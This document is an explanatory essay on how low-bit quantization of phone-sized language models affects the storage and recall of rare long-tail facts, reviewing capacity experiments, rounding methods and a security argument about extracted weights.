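# Low-bit quantization and the loss of rare facts in language models on phones

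## What rounding does to a model's weights, and what a long-tail fact is

A language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next, picks one, and repeats the process with that token added. The computation uses numbers called weights, or parameters, which training sets through many small adjustments over an enormous quantity of text. Everything the finished model can do, from spelling to arithmetic to naming the capital of Peru, depends on their values. A model small enough for a phone has a few billion weights.

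Quantization stores a model's weights in fewer bits by rounding them to a small set of allowed values. Phones need it because even a small model takes up several gigabytes in its original format. Rounding discards information, and a common claim is that rare facts are lost first, while the model can still reason and write fluently. This claim is the basis for a security argument that someone who copies a model's files off a phone would get less of the dangerous information that the original model contained.

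### Rounding a group of weights

A bit is a 0 or 1, so 16 bits can form 65,536 patterns and 4 bits can form 16. Developers normally release a model in a 16-bit format, which is what "full precision" means for language models. *A Survey of Low-bit Large Language Models* (Gong, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes the two usual formats. FP16 uses one bit for the sign, five for the exponent (which sets the magnitude) and ten for the digits. BF16 uses eight for the exponent and seven for the digits, so it covers a far wider range in coarser steps. A 4-bit integer can represent only the whole numbers from −8 to 7.

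Getting from 16 bits to 4 takes a scale, a number that a group of neighbouring weights shares:

code = round(weight / scale)

restored value = code × scale

The phone stores the codes and the scale, and multiplies each code by the scale when the model runs. (The general formula in the survey adds an offset for groups that are not centred on zero, and clips any code outside the allowed range.) For example, in the group −0.30, 0.02, 0.11, 0.47, the largest absolute value is 0.47. The largest positive code is 7, so the scale is 0.47/7, or about 0.067.

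| Weight | Weight / scale | Code | Restored value |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | −4.47 | −4 | −0.27 |
| 0.02 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.11 | 1.64 | 2 | 0.13 |
| 0.47 | 7.00 | 7 | 0.47 |

The largest weight stays the same, the smallest becomes zero, and the other two change slightly. The rounding error can't exceed half the scale, which is about 0.034 here.

At 2 bits the codes run only from −2 to 1. The scale becomes 0.47, and the same group becomes −0.47, 0, 0, 0.47. The second and third weights are now indistinguishable, and the first is off by more than half its size. The group is now effectively ternary, meaning that each weight is −1, 0 or 1 times a scale. Storing one of three values takes about 1.58 bits per weight (the base-2 logarithm of 3), a figure that appears in the names of some low-bit models.

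Because the largest weight in a group sets the scale, one outlier can make the others much less accurate. If the 0.47 were 4.7, the 4-bit scale would grow tenfold, to 0.67, and the other three weights would all round to zero. In smaller groups an outlier affects fewer weights, but every group needs its own scale, which takes up space. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *The case for 4-bit precision*, calculate that a 16-bit scale for every 64 weights adds 16/64 = 0.25 bits per weight, so a "4-bit" model really uses 4.25. With groups of 16, the same scale would add a whole bit. Shrinking the group from 1,024 weights to 64 improved accuracy on their 4-bit Pythia models almost as much as moving to 5 bits would have, for a quarter of the extra storage. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models*, saw the same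 pattern at 3 bits on the newer Qwen3 family, where groups of 32 or 64 lost much less than groups of 1,024.

So the damage to a model depends on how the rounding scale is chosen as well as on the number of bits. In *Optimal Post-Training Quantization Scales and Where to Find Them* (2026), a 3-billion-weight Llama model scored 62.0 on a benchmark at BF16. Plain rounding with the largest-value scale, in groups of 16, lowered the score to 60.3 at 4 bits, 50.7 at 3 bits and 32.3 at 2 bits. With scales from an optimising procedure called PiSO, the model scored 61.9, 59.8 and 44.3 at the same bit widths, so the advantage of PiSO grew from 1.6 points at 4 bits to 12.0 points at 2 bits.

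### Why phones need it

Three billion weights take 6 GB at 16 bits each, 1.5 GB at 4 bits and 0.75 GB at 2 bits, not counting scales. Adding a 16-bit scale for every 64 weights brings the 4-bit file to about 1.6 GB. A phone with 8 GB of memory also has to hold its operating system and open apps, so the 6 GB version can't realistically fit.

Speed is another reason to use fewer bits. To produce one token, an ordinary model has to read nearly all of its weights from memory. If a phone's memory delivers 50 GB a second, the 16-bit model can produce at most about eight tokens a second and the 4-bit model about 33, however fast the processor is. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer make this point for graphics processors, where loading a number usually takes over 100 times as long as doing arithmetic with it.

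They also asked how best to use a fixed number of bits, for example on 60 billion weights at 4 bits each or 30 billion at 8. Across more than 35,000 experiments, the larger model nearly always performed better, down to 4 bits. At 3 bits the advantage reversed. A developer with 1.5 GB to fill therefore has good reason to ship 3 billion weights at 4 bits rather than 750 million at full precision, even though rounding degrades the larger model somewhat.

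### Rounding after training and rounding during it

The rounding above uses only the weights. Post-training quantization (PTQ), which is applied to a finished model, usually also uses a calibration set, a small sample of text. The widely used method GPTQ runs this text through the model layer by layer and records the signals that reach each layer. It then chooses rounded weights Ŵ that keep the layer's output close to the original by making ‖WX − ŴX‖² small, where W is the original weights and X the recorded signals. Errors in weights that multiply large signals add more to this sum, so GPTQ keeps them smaller, while a weight that the calibration text barely uses can end up further from its original value.

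This might hurt rare facts in particular, because a hundred or so samples of text will not cover most of what a model has stored. Zhou and colleagues varied the calibration set from 8 samples to 1,024 and found that accuracy rose with its size and then levelled off, and that memorized facts were especially sensitive to its size. These results are consistent with the idea but don't prove it.

Quantization-aware training (QAT) rounds the weights while the model is still learning, so that training can adapt to the rounding. Training adjusts each weight according to how a slight change in it would affect the error, but a slight change usually leaves the rounded weight the same and so has no effect on the error. *A Comprehensive Survey of Compression Algorithms for Language Models* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2024) explains the usual solution, the straight-through estimator. The model computes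 its output with rounded weights, but when training works backwards through the rounding step, it treats the slope of that step as 1 and adjusts the underlying unrounded weights accordingly.

QAT takes far more computation than PTQ, and Gong and colleagues note that developers often reserve it for very low precisions, where simple rounding does the most damage. PTQ alters a model after it has learned how to store information, while QAT lets the model rearrange what it stores to suit the coarser weights. A finding about which facts PTQ destroys may therefore not hold for a phone model that went through QAT.

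### Recall, reasoning, fluency and perplexity

Factual recall means producing a fact from the weights alone, without a document or answer options. For example, a model recalls a fact when it answers "Florence" to the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?" Zhou and colleagues call this memorization, describe it as "exact lookup", and test it with trivia questions.

Reasoning means working through several steps to an answer that is not stored anywhere. *A theatre has 12 rows of 40 seats, and 35 seats are empty. How many people are sitting down?* Every number is in the question, but the model has to work out the steps (12 × 40 = 480, then 480 − 35 = 445). Fluency is the ability to write grammatical, connected text, such as a two-sentence note thanking a neighbour for watering the plants, and it doesn't require rare facts or several steps of working.

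MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, tests both stored knowledge and some skill in applying it. A model that has lost both still gets a quarter of the four-option questions right by guessing. Zhou and colleagues correct for this by dividing the model's gain over chance by the largest possible gain, so a score of 40% becomes (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.20. Without such a correction, rounding appears to do less damage to a model's knowledge on a multiple-choice test than on open questions about the same facts.

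The most common measure in quantization papers is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text on average, so lower is better. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) describes it as the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. Suppose those probabilities were 1/2, 1/8, 1/2 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256, the fourth root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. *Calibration and Transformation-Free Weight-Only LLMs Quantization via Dynamic Grouping* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Llama model with 3 billion weights had a perplexity of 7.81 on Wikipedia text at full precision. At 4 bits, it had 8.43 with the paper's method and 12.23 with GPTQ's default settings.

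Perplexity is closest to a measure of fluency, and it can hide the loss of rare facts. In the toy example, let the first token be the name of a small town. If rounding halves its probability from 1/2 to 1/4 and raises the probability of one of the other tokens from 1/8 to 1/4, the perplexity is still 4. Names and dates are also a small share of the tokens in most text, so they have little weight in the average.

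This happens in practice too. In *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed models on financial tasks, GPTQ gave better perplexity than AWQ, another compression method, but consistently did worse on questions that required numerical answers. *Compressing LLMs* (2023) reports that compressed models got facts wrong that the original got right, even when perplexity had barely changed. But Dettmers and Zettlemoyer found that perplexity tracked average accuracy on four standard tests closely (correlation −0.94), and preferred it as the less noisy measure. None of those tests covers obscure facts, so the correlation supports using perplexity to judge general ability but has little bearing on recall.

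### What makes a fact long-tail

A small number of facts appear constantly in web text, while a very large number appear only once or a few times. These rare facts are the long tail. *RPDR* (2026) counts a question as long-tail when its subject, the person or thing it asks about, occurs no more often than some threshold. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) instead counts the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer. If the question is where Dante was born, a page about Dante that never mentions Florence doesn't count. This count is rough, since about 60% of the documents contained relevant information when people checked a sample of 300 question–document pairs, but it is a strong predictor of accuracy. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when they had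 about ten relevant documents and over 55% when they had ten thousand.

Models seem to do worse on questions about obscure things because fewer training documents cover them, not because the questions are harder. Kandpal and colleagues found that human annotators who were given the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the reverse of the models' pattern. When the researchers deleted the relevant documents for a sample of questions and retrained a 4.8-billion-weight model from scratch, accuracy fell sharply on questions that had previously had many relevant documents.

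A long-tail fact is arbitrary as well as rare. A model can correctly judge that 572 is less than 120,523, even though that statement may never have appeared in any training text, because it follows from a rule. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, call such facts systematic and contrast them with arbitrary facts, which can't be derived from a rule. Birthdays are a clear example of arbitrary facts. Einstein's is on countless pages, but a minor official's may be on only one, and you can't work it out from anything else about the official. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect a model that has had only its initial training to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

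A long-tail fact is a fact that rarely appears in training text and cannot be inferred from other facts. Some researchers use the term more broadly. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, find no agreed definition in the literature and include procedures and tacit know-how that people seldom write down, such as how a specialist works through a diagnosis. The trivia tests above do not measure this kind of knowledge, which does not fit into questions with one-word answers.

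Even at full precision, models do poorly on long-tail facts. Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion weights to answer questions about rare facts well unaided, several hundred thousand times more than a phone can hold. Rounding can only remove facts that a small model has already stored.

### The argument

The case for treating rounding as a safeguard has four premises:

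1. Rounding to a few bits per weight removes rare facts before it removes other abilities.
2. The information that makes a model hazardous, such as biological, chemical or cyber knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm, consists of rare facts.
3. Phones ship models whose weights developers have rounded far enough for this to happen.
4. Someone who copies the weights off a phone cannot undo the loss.

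If all four hold, weights extracted from a phone are less dangerous than the full-precision model, and shipping the rounded model gives away less than publishing the original.

The claim about rare facts combines two comparisons that studies often test separately: whether quantization removes rare facts before common ones, and whether it harms recall more than reasoning. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order*, found that pruning (deleting weights) and quantization both removed rare answers before common ones. The evidence on recall and reasoning is mixed, and Zhou and colleagues found reasoning to be the ability most sensitive to precision. The safeguard works only if a model loses rare facts before both common facts and reasoning. If a phone model loses rare facts and its ability to reason at about the same rate, it is just a worse model,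 and its maker will use more bits.

Evidence that phone models lose rare facts also has to come from the bit width phones use. *Through a Compressed Lens* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found only modest losses of recall at 4 and 8 bits and did not test anything lower. Zhou and colleagues found that 2-bit post-training quantization left Qwen3 models close to random guessing on multiple-choice tests, while 3 bits was usable. If rare facts vanish at 2 bits but not at 4, a phone with 4-bit weights still has them.

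## How many bits of fact a rounded weight can hold

Nobody knows how many facts an ordinary language model has stored, so it is hard to say what share of them rounding destroys. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) avoided this problem in *Physics of Language Models* by training models from scratch only on invented biographies. They generated biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and gender. They picked every value at random from a list of known length, so they knew exactly how much information the text contained.

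### Counting the bits a model has learned

The number of bits in a fact is the base-2 logarithm of the number of values it could have. There are 200 possible birth cities, so a birth city carries log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. There are 67,200 possible birth dates (12 months × 28 days × 200 years), so a birth date carries about 16 bits. The six attributes together carry 47.6 bits per person.

A model may have learned only part of a fact. To measure how much, Allen-Zhu and Li take the probability that the model gives to the correct value and turn it into a loss, which is minus the logarithm of that probability. The learned bits are the bits in the fact minus the loss. For a birth city:

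| Probability given to the correct city | Loss (bits) | Learned bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7.6 |
| 1/4 | 2.0 | 5.6 |
| 1/200 (pure guessing) | 7.6 | 0 |
| 1/1,000 | 10.0 | −2.3 |

The last row describes a model that is confident in the wrong cities. It scores below zero, worse than a model that guesses.

Only the tokens that state a fact count. A model that can finish a stock phrase about someone's education has learned some English and nothing about the person. Knowledge capacity is then

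capacity = people × (learned bits per name + learned bits per person's attributes) / number of weights

The count includes names because the model also has to learn which of 160 million possible names belong to the people in the data. A model with 100 million weights that has learned 220 million bits has a capacity of 2.2 bits per weight. Allen-Zhu and Li also prove that the weights must contain at least as many bits as the model has learned, so capacity can't exceed 8 bits per weight in a model with 8-bit weights, or 1.58 in a ternary model.

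They trained models of the GPT-2 type with between 1 million and half a billion weights, and showed each person's facts 1,000 times. The highest capacity was between 2 and 2.3 bits per weight, whatever the depth or width of the model. Llama and Mistral designs gave nearly the same result. After extra training on questions about half of the people, the models could use the facts they had stored to answer questions about the other half. Accuracy fell noticeably, by a factor of about 1.2, only in models at their capacity limit.

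Then they rounded the trained models with GPTQ, using 1,000 biographies as the calibration text. At 8 bits (int8), capacity didn't change, even for models already storing as many facts as they could. At 4 bits (int4), it dropped from 2 to 0.7 bits per weight. They suspected that good 4-bit models would need quantization-aware training (QAT), but didn't test this.

### Why another method gives 3.6 bits

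Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured storage alone by training models on random data, which has no patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. A model that has memorized a sequence gives it a higher probability, so the sequence can be encoded in fewer bits using the model. The number of bits saved, summed over the data, is the amount the model has memorized. As they enlarged the data set, this total levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

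Raising the precision from 16 to 32 bits increased average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight. So most of the bits in a 16-bit weight don't store data either, which fits with the finding that int8 loses nothing. A 4-bit weight could in principle still hold 3.5 bits, but only with almost perfect packing. A ternary weight can't hold that much, because it has only three possible values.

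The two estimates differ mostly because they count different things. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Linger and Lose*, trained full-precision models on the biographies and applied both methods to them. Allen-Zhu and Li's formula gave 1.7 bits per weight for a model with about 25 million weights, or close to 2 without counting the input and output layers. Morris and colleagues' method gave 3.0 to 3.3 bits per weight for models of 10 and 25 million weights. It counts anything the model has memorized about a person, whereas the formula counts only the name and six attributes. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) treats the two estimates as a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight, and uses that range to estimate the size of models whose size is undisclosed from the obscure facts they can recall.

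For the security argument the lower figure is the more useful one, because it counts facts that someone could ask about.

### From biographies to a phone model

At 2 bits of fact per weight, a phone model with 3 billion weights could hold 6 billion bits, or about 126 million biographies at 47.6 bits per person, not counting the names. At the 0.7 bits per weight left after 4-bit GPTQ, it could hold about 44 million.

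A real model will hold far fewer bits per weight than this. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored 2 bits per weight only after seeing each fact 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit after seeing it 100 times. Rare facts appear far fewer than 100 times.

Ordinary training text also contains much that isn't worth memorizing, such as the serial numbers of random products. To imitate this, they mixed the biographies with seven times as much text about other people, most of whom the model saw at most once. After 100 exposures, capacity for the useful biographies was 20 times lower than without this junk text. That would be 0.05 bits per weight, or about 3 million biographies for the phone model. With 1,000 exposures, capacity was only 1.3 times lower. Adding a special token at the start of each useful text also helped, making capacity at 100 exposures only 2 times lower. Highly repetitive junk did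 no harm. A developer who filters the training text well should therefore get more facts into the same weights.

The biography models also need to do little besides store facts. Li divides a model's weights into a share for facts, a share for skills such as reasoning and following instructions, and a share for language itself. A phone assistant needs all three. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorized individual passages until they reached capacity, then memorized less of each passage and learned more general patterns. One of their examples, an 8-billion-weight model trained on 15 trillion tokens, has room for about 0.002 bits per token at 3.6 bits per weight.

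### Training with rounded weights

Allen-Zhu and Li's idea that QAT might rescue 4-bit models went untested for two years, until Paudel and Sheshappanavar tried it on the same kind of biographies. They trained models of about 2.5, 10, 25 and 50 million weights, each at full precision (FP16), int8, int4, int3 and ternary. All the low-bit models kept their input and output layers at 4 bits, so in the "ternary" models only the layers in between are ternary. Each model was trained on 2.25 bits of data per weight, a level they call full load because it is slightly more than the model could store.

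Their main measure is retention, the capacity of a low-bit model as a fraction of that of an identically trained FP16 model:

| Weights | int8 | int4 | int3 | ternary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5M | 0.979 | 0.893 | 0.660 | 0.364 |
| 10M | 0.936 | 0.686 | 0.468 | 0.235 |
| 25M | 0.926 | 0.581 | 0.320 | 0.090 |
| 50M | 0.754 | 0.316 | 0.504 | 0.058 |

At 2.5 million weights, a 4-bit model kept nearly 90% of its capacity, which supports Allen-Zhu and Li's guess. Retention fell as the models grew, and the largest ternary model kept about 6%. The one reversal was at 50 million weights, where int3 beat int4, probably by chance, because the int8, int4 and int3 figures at that size each come from a single training run. The int4 figure becomes 0.490 under a different rule for handling negative scores.

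Perplexity barely reflected this. The next table compares a ternary model's increase in perplexity over the FP16 model with its decrease in stored information.

| Weights | Perplexity, ternary relative to FP16 | Capacity, FP16 relative to ternary |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5M | 1.39× | 2.7× |
| 10M | 1.41× | 4.3× |
| 25M | 1.58× | 11.1× |
| 50M | 2.88× | 17.1× |

Between 2.5 million and 25 million weights, the perplexity penalty barely changed while the capacity gap grew fourfold. The jump to 2.88 at 50 million weights comes from two of the three ternary runs, which ended with a very high training loss.

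Rounding after training did much worse than quantization-aware training (QAT). Paudel and Sheshappanavar took their finished FP16 models with 25 million weights and applied GPTQ, AWQ, plain rounding and NF4, a 4-bit format with unevenly spaced values. At int8, the rounded models stayed near the original 1.7 bits of fact per weight. At int4, the four methods left between 0.12 and 0.17 bits, against 1.0 for a model trained at int4 from the start. At int3 and ternary, rounding after training left 0.000. Paudel and Sheshappanavar set negative results to zero, so a zero means that the rounded model predicted the facts no better than guessing, and possibly worse.

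Their int4 result for GPTQ, 0.14 bits, is also much lower than Allen-Zhu and Li's 0.7. They wrote their own version of GPTQ and rounded to the same set of values as in their training runs, which may explain some of the difference, but they don't discuss the gap. 4-bit GPTQ destroys about two-thirds of a full model's capacity by the higher figure, or more than 90% by the lower one.

### The ternary collapse

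Retention fell as the models grew, even though the number of people grew in proportion to the number of weights. If ternary weights simply had too little room, retention should have stayed the same. To find out whether the increase in weights or in people caused the drop, Paudel and Sheshappanavar trained the 25-million-weight model on 371,000 people instead of 1.12 million. The ternary model learned 0.36 bits per weight with 371,000 people but only 0.16 with 1.12 million. The FP16 model rose from 0.72 to 1.72 with the larger number of people, as expected. A 50-million-weight ternary model trained on only 371,000 people kept 78% of the capacity of its FP16 counterpart.

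They then measured capacity throughout training. The fully loaded ternary models first learned a fair amount and then lost most of it before training ended. The cause was the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. In the standard "cosine" schedule, the rate starts at 0.0005 and falls smoothly to a tenth of that. The models with 25 million weights began losing what they had learned when the rate had dropped to between 0.0001 and 0.00016.

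Either the decline in the rate or the time spent at low rates could have done the damage. To separate the two, models that had not collapsed were each held at a fixed rate for up to 500 exposures. All eight runs held between 0.0001 and 0.0002 collapsed, after 170 to 410 exposures, though the rate never changed. At 0.0003, one of two runs collapsed late, and at 0.0004 the models were stable. Lowering the rate helped at first. Within ten exposures, capacity rose from about 0.34 to between 0.40 and 0.49 bits per weight, and only then fell.

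This suggests keeping the rate high for nearly all of training and dropping it quickly at the end. They tried this, with a final cooldown lasting 10% of training, which cut the time spent at the dangerous rates from about 230 exposures to about 23. These are the results at 25 million weights (the retention column divides by the FP16 capacity under the standard schedule):

| Format | Bits per weight, standard schedule | Bits per weight, short cooldown | Retention, short cooldown |
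|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 1.720 | 1.644 | 0.96 |
| int8 | 1.593 | 1.684 | 0.98 |
| int4 | 0.999 | 1.229 | 0.71 |
| int3 | 0.551 | 0.898 | 0.52 |
| ternary | 0.155 | 0.412 | 0.24 |

The new schedule helped more at lower precision. It also stopped retention from declining with model size. Ternary retention was 0.257, 0.240 and 0.247 at 10, 25 and 50 million weights, a 4.3-fold improvement for the largest model. The remaining loss, about three-quarters, is unexplained.

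Returning to the original, safe learning rate for 250 more exposures didn't repair three collapsed models. They ended up at 0.13 to 0.16 bits per weight, while a new model trained from scratch at that rate reached 0.27 in the same number of exposures. Longer training might still repair them, but this wasn't tested.

It is less clear that the collapse destroys facts. Measured separately for each kind of token, collapsed models of this size still predicted names, cities, days and years about as well as before. All of the extra loss came from the birth month, which none of the ternary models tested at that size learned to predict better than chance. The output layer has a row of weights for each token, and training kept enlarging the rows for the twelve months without getting the months right. In one run the average size of these rows grew from 18.5 to 41.7, and the model became extremely confident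 in the wrong months.

A month carries only 3.6 bits, but one collapsed model's average loss on it was 13.1 bits, so the capacity formula gave the month −9.5 bits per person. Similar models that hadn't collapsed had learned only about five to seven bits per person over all six attributes, so the sum for the collapsed model's attributes fell below zero. Paudel and Sheshappanavar counted that sum as zero, and the remaining capacity, 0.12 bits per weight, came almost entirely from the names.

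Changing the data confirmed that the birth month caused the collapse. Removing the month prevented the collapse, and so did making it depend on the person's first name, so that the model could learn it. Replacing the whole birth date with an unrelated tag with twelve random values brought capacity back down to the collapsed level. Training the output layer at a tenth of the normal learning rate from the start also prevented the collapse.

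So the retention of 0.058 for the largest ternary model is a poor guide to how much someone could extract from it. Paudel and Sheshappanavar leave open how much of the collapse is lost knowledge, and the method of Morris and colleagues detected no loss in collapsed models with 25 million weights. The loss that remains with the short cooldown is better established, because every scoring method tried put ternary retention between 0.22 and 0.26 at 25 and 50 million weights. The int4 row is probably more relevant to phone models, and it shows that a well-trained model kept about 70%.

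Whether rounding happens during or after training also affects which model is the better choice for a developer. A 1.5 GB file can hold 3 billion weights at int4 or 1.5 billion at int8, not counting scales. With GPTQ and Allen-Zhu and Li's figures, the int4 model would store 2.1 billion bits of fact and the int8 model 3.0 billion. With QAT and the short cooldown, the int4 model would store 3.7 billion and the int8 model 2.5 billion. These estimates assume that the figures hold for models a hundred times larger than those tested.

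### More training text makes rounding more harmful

Ordinary text gives a rougher measure, since nobody can count the facts in it, but it allows tests on more realistic data. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 models on ordinary text at precisions from 3 to 16 bits, and checked their predictions on models with up to 1.7 billion weights. They describe low-precision training as a reduction in the effective number of weights:

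effective weights = weights × (1 − e^(−bits/γ))

Here γ is a constant fitted to the data. If γ were 3, for example, a model trained with 8-bit weights would perform like an FP16 model with 93% as many weights, and a 4-bit model like one with 74%. The fits by Kumar and colleagues imply that if intermediate results are also stored in fewer than 4 bits, the model must be more than four times larger to compensate. Paudel and Sheshappanavar point out that the formula predicts a ternary retention of about 0.25, very close to their result with the short cooldown. This is weak confirmation because 1.58 bits lies outside the range Kumar and colleagues fitted, and the prediction needs an extra term that appears only in an appendix.

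For rounding after training, they found that the added loss grows exponentially as bits are removed, and also grows with the amount of text the model has been trained on:

added loss ≈ C × (training tokens / weights)^a × e^(−bits/b)

where C, a and b are again fitted constants. In their interpretation, a model trained on more text packs more information into each weight, so a given rounding error does more damage. Past a certain point, additional training text makes the rounded model worse. Models trained at low precision suffered less from further rounding.

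This matters for phones because developers usually train small models on far more text than the roughly 20 tokens per weight that use computing power efficiently. Kumar and colleagues put the ratio at about 2,000 for the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 and over 1,000 for the Gemma 2 family. If their formula holds at those ratios, post-training quantization does the most damage to small models with a lot of training. But they measured only the average loss on text, which is a poor measure of how well a model keeps rare facts.

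### How far the synthetic results carry over

The largest model in *Linger and Lose* has about one-sixtieth as many weights as a 3-billion-weight phone model. At full precision this difference probably doesn't matter much, since Allen-Zhu and Li found the same 2 bits per weight across a 500-fold range of sizes. For low-bit models, there is no evidence above 50 million weights. The retention table shows retention falling steadily as models get larger, which would be alarming if it continued, but the short cooldown removed this decline in ternary models.

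Real models also seem to tolerate rounding better than the biography models. Wang and colleagues found only modest losses of recall at 4 bits, and Zhou and colleagues found 3-bit Qwen3 models usable, while every 3-bit biography model rounded after training scored zero. Paudel and Sheshappanavar acknowledge that other researchers have made usable 3-bit models with GPTQ. The tests on real models may be too easy to detect the loss, since a model can forget many obscure facts and still pass a benchmark. Alternatively, the biography models may be unusually fragile because they are filled to capacity with random data, so even the smallest error in a weight disturbs some fact.

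The experiment with fewer people gives some support to the second explanation, since ternary models kept much more when they had less to store. It is hard to say whether a phone model counts as full. Its training text contains far more information than its weights can hold, but Morris and colleagues found that a model in that position starts to replace memorized passages with general patterns. Nobody has measured how close a phone model's store of facts is to capacity.

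It is also unknown whether the ternary collapse happens outside the laboratory. The collapse requires a token that the model is repeatedly trained to predict but never learns, and Paudel and Sheshappanavar didn't test whether ordinary text contains such tokens. One-off serial numbers and phone numbers may be examples, but the collapse in the biographies came from a single position that appeared in every text, and ordinary text may have no close equivalent.

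In all the rounding experiments on biographies, each person appeared equally often in training, so the results don't show whether rare facts are lost more often than common ones. A retention of 0.7 could mean that a phone model has lost some common facts and some rare ones, or that it has kept all the common facts and lost most of the rare ones.

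## Which facts are lost first

The suspicion that rounding removes obscure facts before familiar ones goes back to work on image classifiers, programs that sort photographs into fixed categories. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues compressed classifiers by pruning and quantization and looked at which photographs they began to get wrong.

Their largest test used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They trained 30 classifiers at each setting to separate the effect of compression from chance. Deleting half of the weights lowered average accuracy only from 76.7% to 75.9%, but accuracy on 170 categories changed by significantly more or less than the average. The 30 classifiers' most common answer changed on 2,193 of about 50,000 photographs. These were already hard for the uncompressed classifier, which got only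 40% of a sample of them right, against 77% of the whole test set. A group of 85 people judged that 44% of the affected photographs needed a fine distinction, such as rock crab against fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the unaffected ones. They also judged that 20% of the affected photographs had a wrong or inadequate label, so some had no clear right answer.

Quantization damaged categories less unevenly than heavy pruning did. Rounding to int8 significantly affected 119 or 144 categories, depending on the method, while deleting 90% of the weights affected 637. The int8 classifiers changed their usual answer on about 2,100 photographs. Classifiers whose weights were reduced only from 32 bits to 16 changed theirs on 2,019, with almost no change in accuracy. Many of these photographs were probably borderline cases, where any small disturbance would change the answer. Hooker and colleagues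 didn't test below 8 bits.

Language models seem to follow a similar pattern. Wang and Bagci's result on rare answers suggests this, and Wang and colleagues found the largest losses in kinds of fact that the original model had only partly learned.

### Why a narrow lead is easy to lose

A language model's probabilities come from scores, one for each token in its vocabulary. If one token scores 1 point higher than another, it is about 2.7 times as likely. A model that always picks the most likely token gets a one-token answer right when the correct token has the highest score, whether it leads by 8 points or by 0.1.

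Rounding changes each weight slightly, and the errors pass through the model's layers and shift its output scores. The scores of the correct answer and the best wrong answer shift by different amounts. If the wrong answer gains more than the correct answer's lead, it scores higher and the model loses the fact.

The table uses invented numbers to show how this could work. In this example, the change in the lead is random and follows a bell curve, with a typical size (standard deviation) of 0.5 points at 4 bits, 1 at 3 bits and 2 at 2 bits. Each percentage is the chance that the wrong answer overtakes the right one.

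| Fact | Lead | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a large country | 8 | 0% | 0% | 0.003% |
| Composer of a lesser-known opera | 2 | 0.003% | 2% | 16% |
| Year a small museum opened | 0.5 | 16% | 31% | 40% |

The same quantization noise affects all three facts, but at 4 bits only the fact about the museum is at any real risk of being lost. At 2 bits the fact about the opera is also at risk, while the fact about the capital is still safe.

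Rare facts probably have narrow leads over wrong answers. Badhe and colleagues describe how the training signal for a fact is proportional to how often the fact appears, so a rare fact gets few adjustments, and later adjustments for common text can overwrite them. Rare facts also share weights with common patterns that interfere with them. Some facts have many plausible wrong answers. For a question about a year, many four-digit numbers are plausible, and Li found that models got as many as 37–47% of questions about years wrong, but under 1% of questions about capital cities.

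This explanation still needs testing. A direct test would record each fact's lead before rounding, then check whether it predicts which facts the rounded model loses and whether popularity improves the prediction once the lead is known. The experiments below sort facts by obscurity instead, so they can support the explanation only indirectly.

If this explanation is right, rounding should also sometimes correct a mistake. When the right year scores half a point below a wrong one, noise can push it into first place. Counting only lost facts would therefore overstate the damage, and reporting only the change in accuracy would hide how many answers had changed. Wang and colleagues found that rounding occasionally improved recall, though they suggest other causes, such as a regularizing effect.

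### Kullback–Leibler divergence

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a rounded model's predictions have moved from the original's. Perplexity compares a model with a text, whereas KL divergence compares two models with each other. At one position in a text it is

divergence = sum over all tokens of p × ln(p / q)

where p is the probability the original model gives to a token and q is the probability the rounded model gives to it. If the two models agree exactly, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is zero. Researchers usually average it over many positions.

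Here are two invented examples, each with the probabilities of the right answer, the best wrong answer and everything else:

| Fact | Original | Rounded | Divergence | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 0.99, 0.01, 0 | 0.90, 0.10, 0 | 0.071 | Still right |
| Obscure | 0.45, 0.40, 0.15 | 0.40, 0.45, 0.15 | 0.006 | Now wrong |

The KL divergence is twelve times larger for the well-known fact, but the model loses only the obscure one. So KL divergence measures the overall amount of noise well but doesn't reliably show which answers have changed.

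### A ladder of obscure questions

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, April 2026) is a test of 1,400 questions, ranked by the obscurity of the facts into seven tiers of 200. Tier 1 includes the name of the strait between Sicily and mainland Italy, tier 3 includes the composer of the opera *Prince Igor*, and tier 7 includes the opening date of a small bridge in El Brull, Spain.

Li assigned the questions to tiers using six "landmark" models of increasing size. A question belongs to tier 3, for example, if a 32-billion-weight model answers it correctly and a 7.6-billion-weight model does not. Tier 7 holds the questions that none of the six could answer. Li discarded the roughly 15% of questions that a smaller landmark got right and a larger one got wrong.

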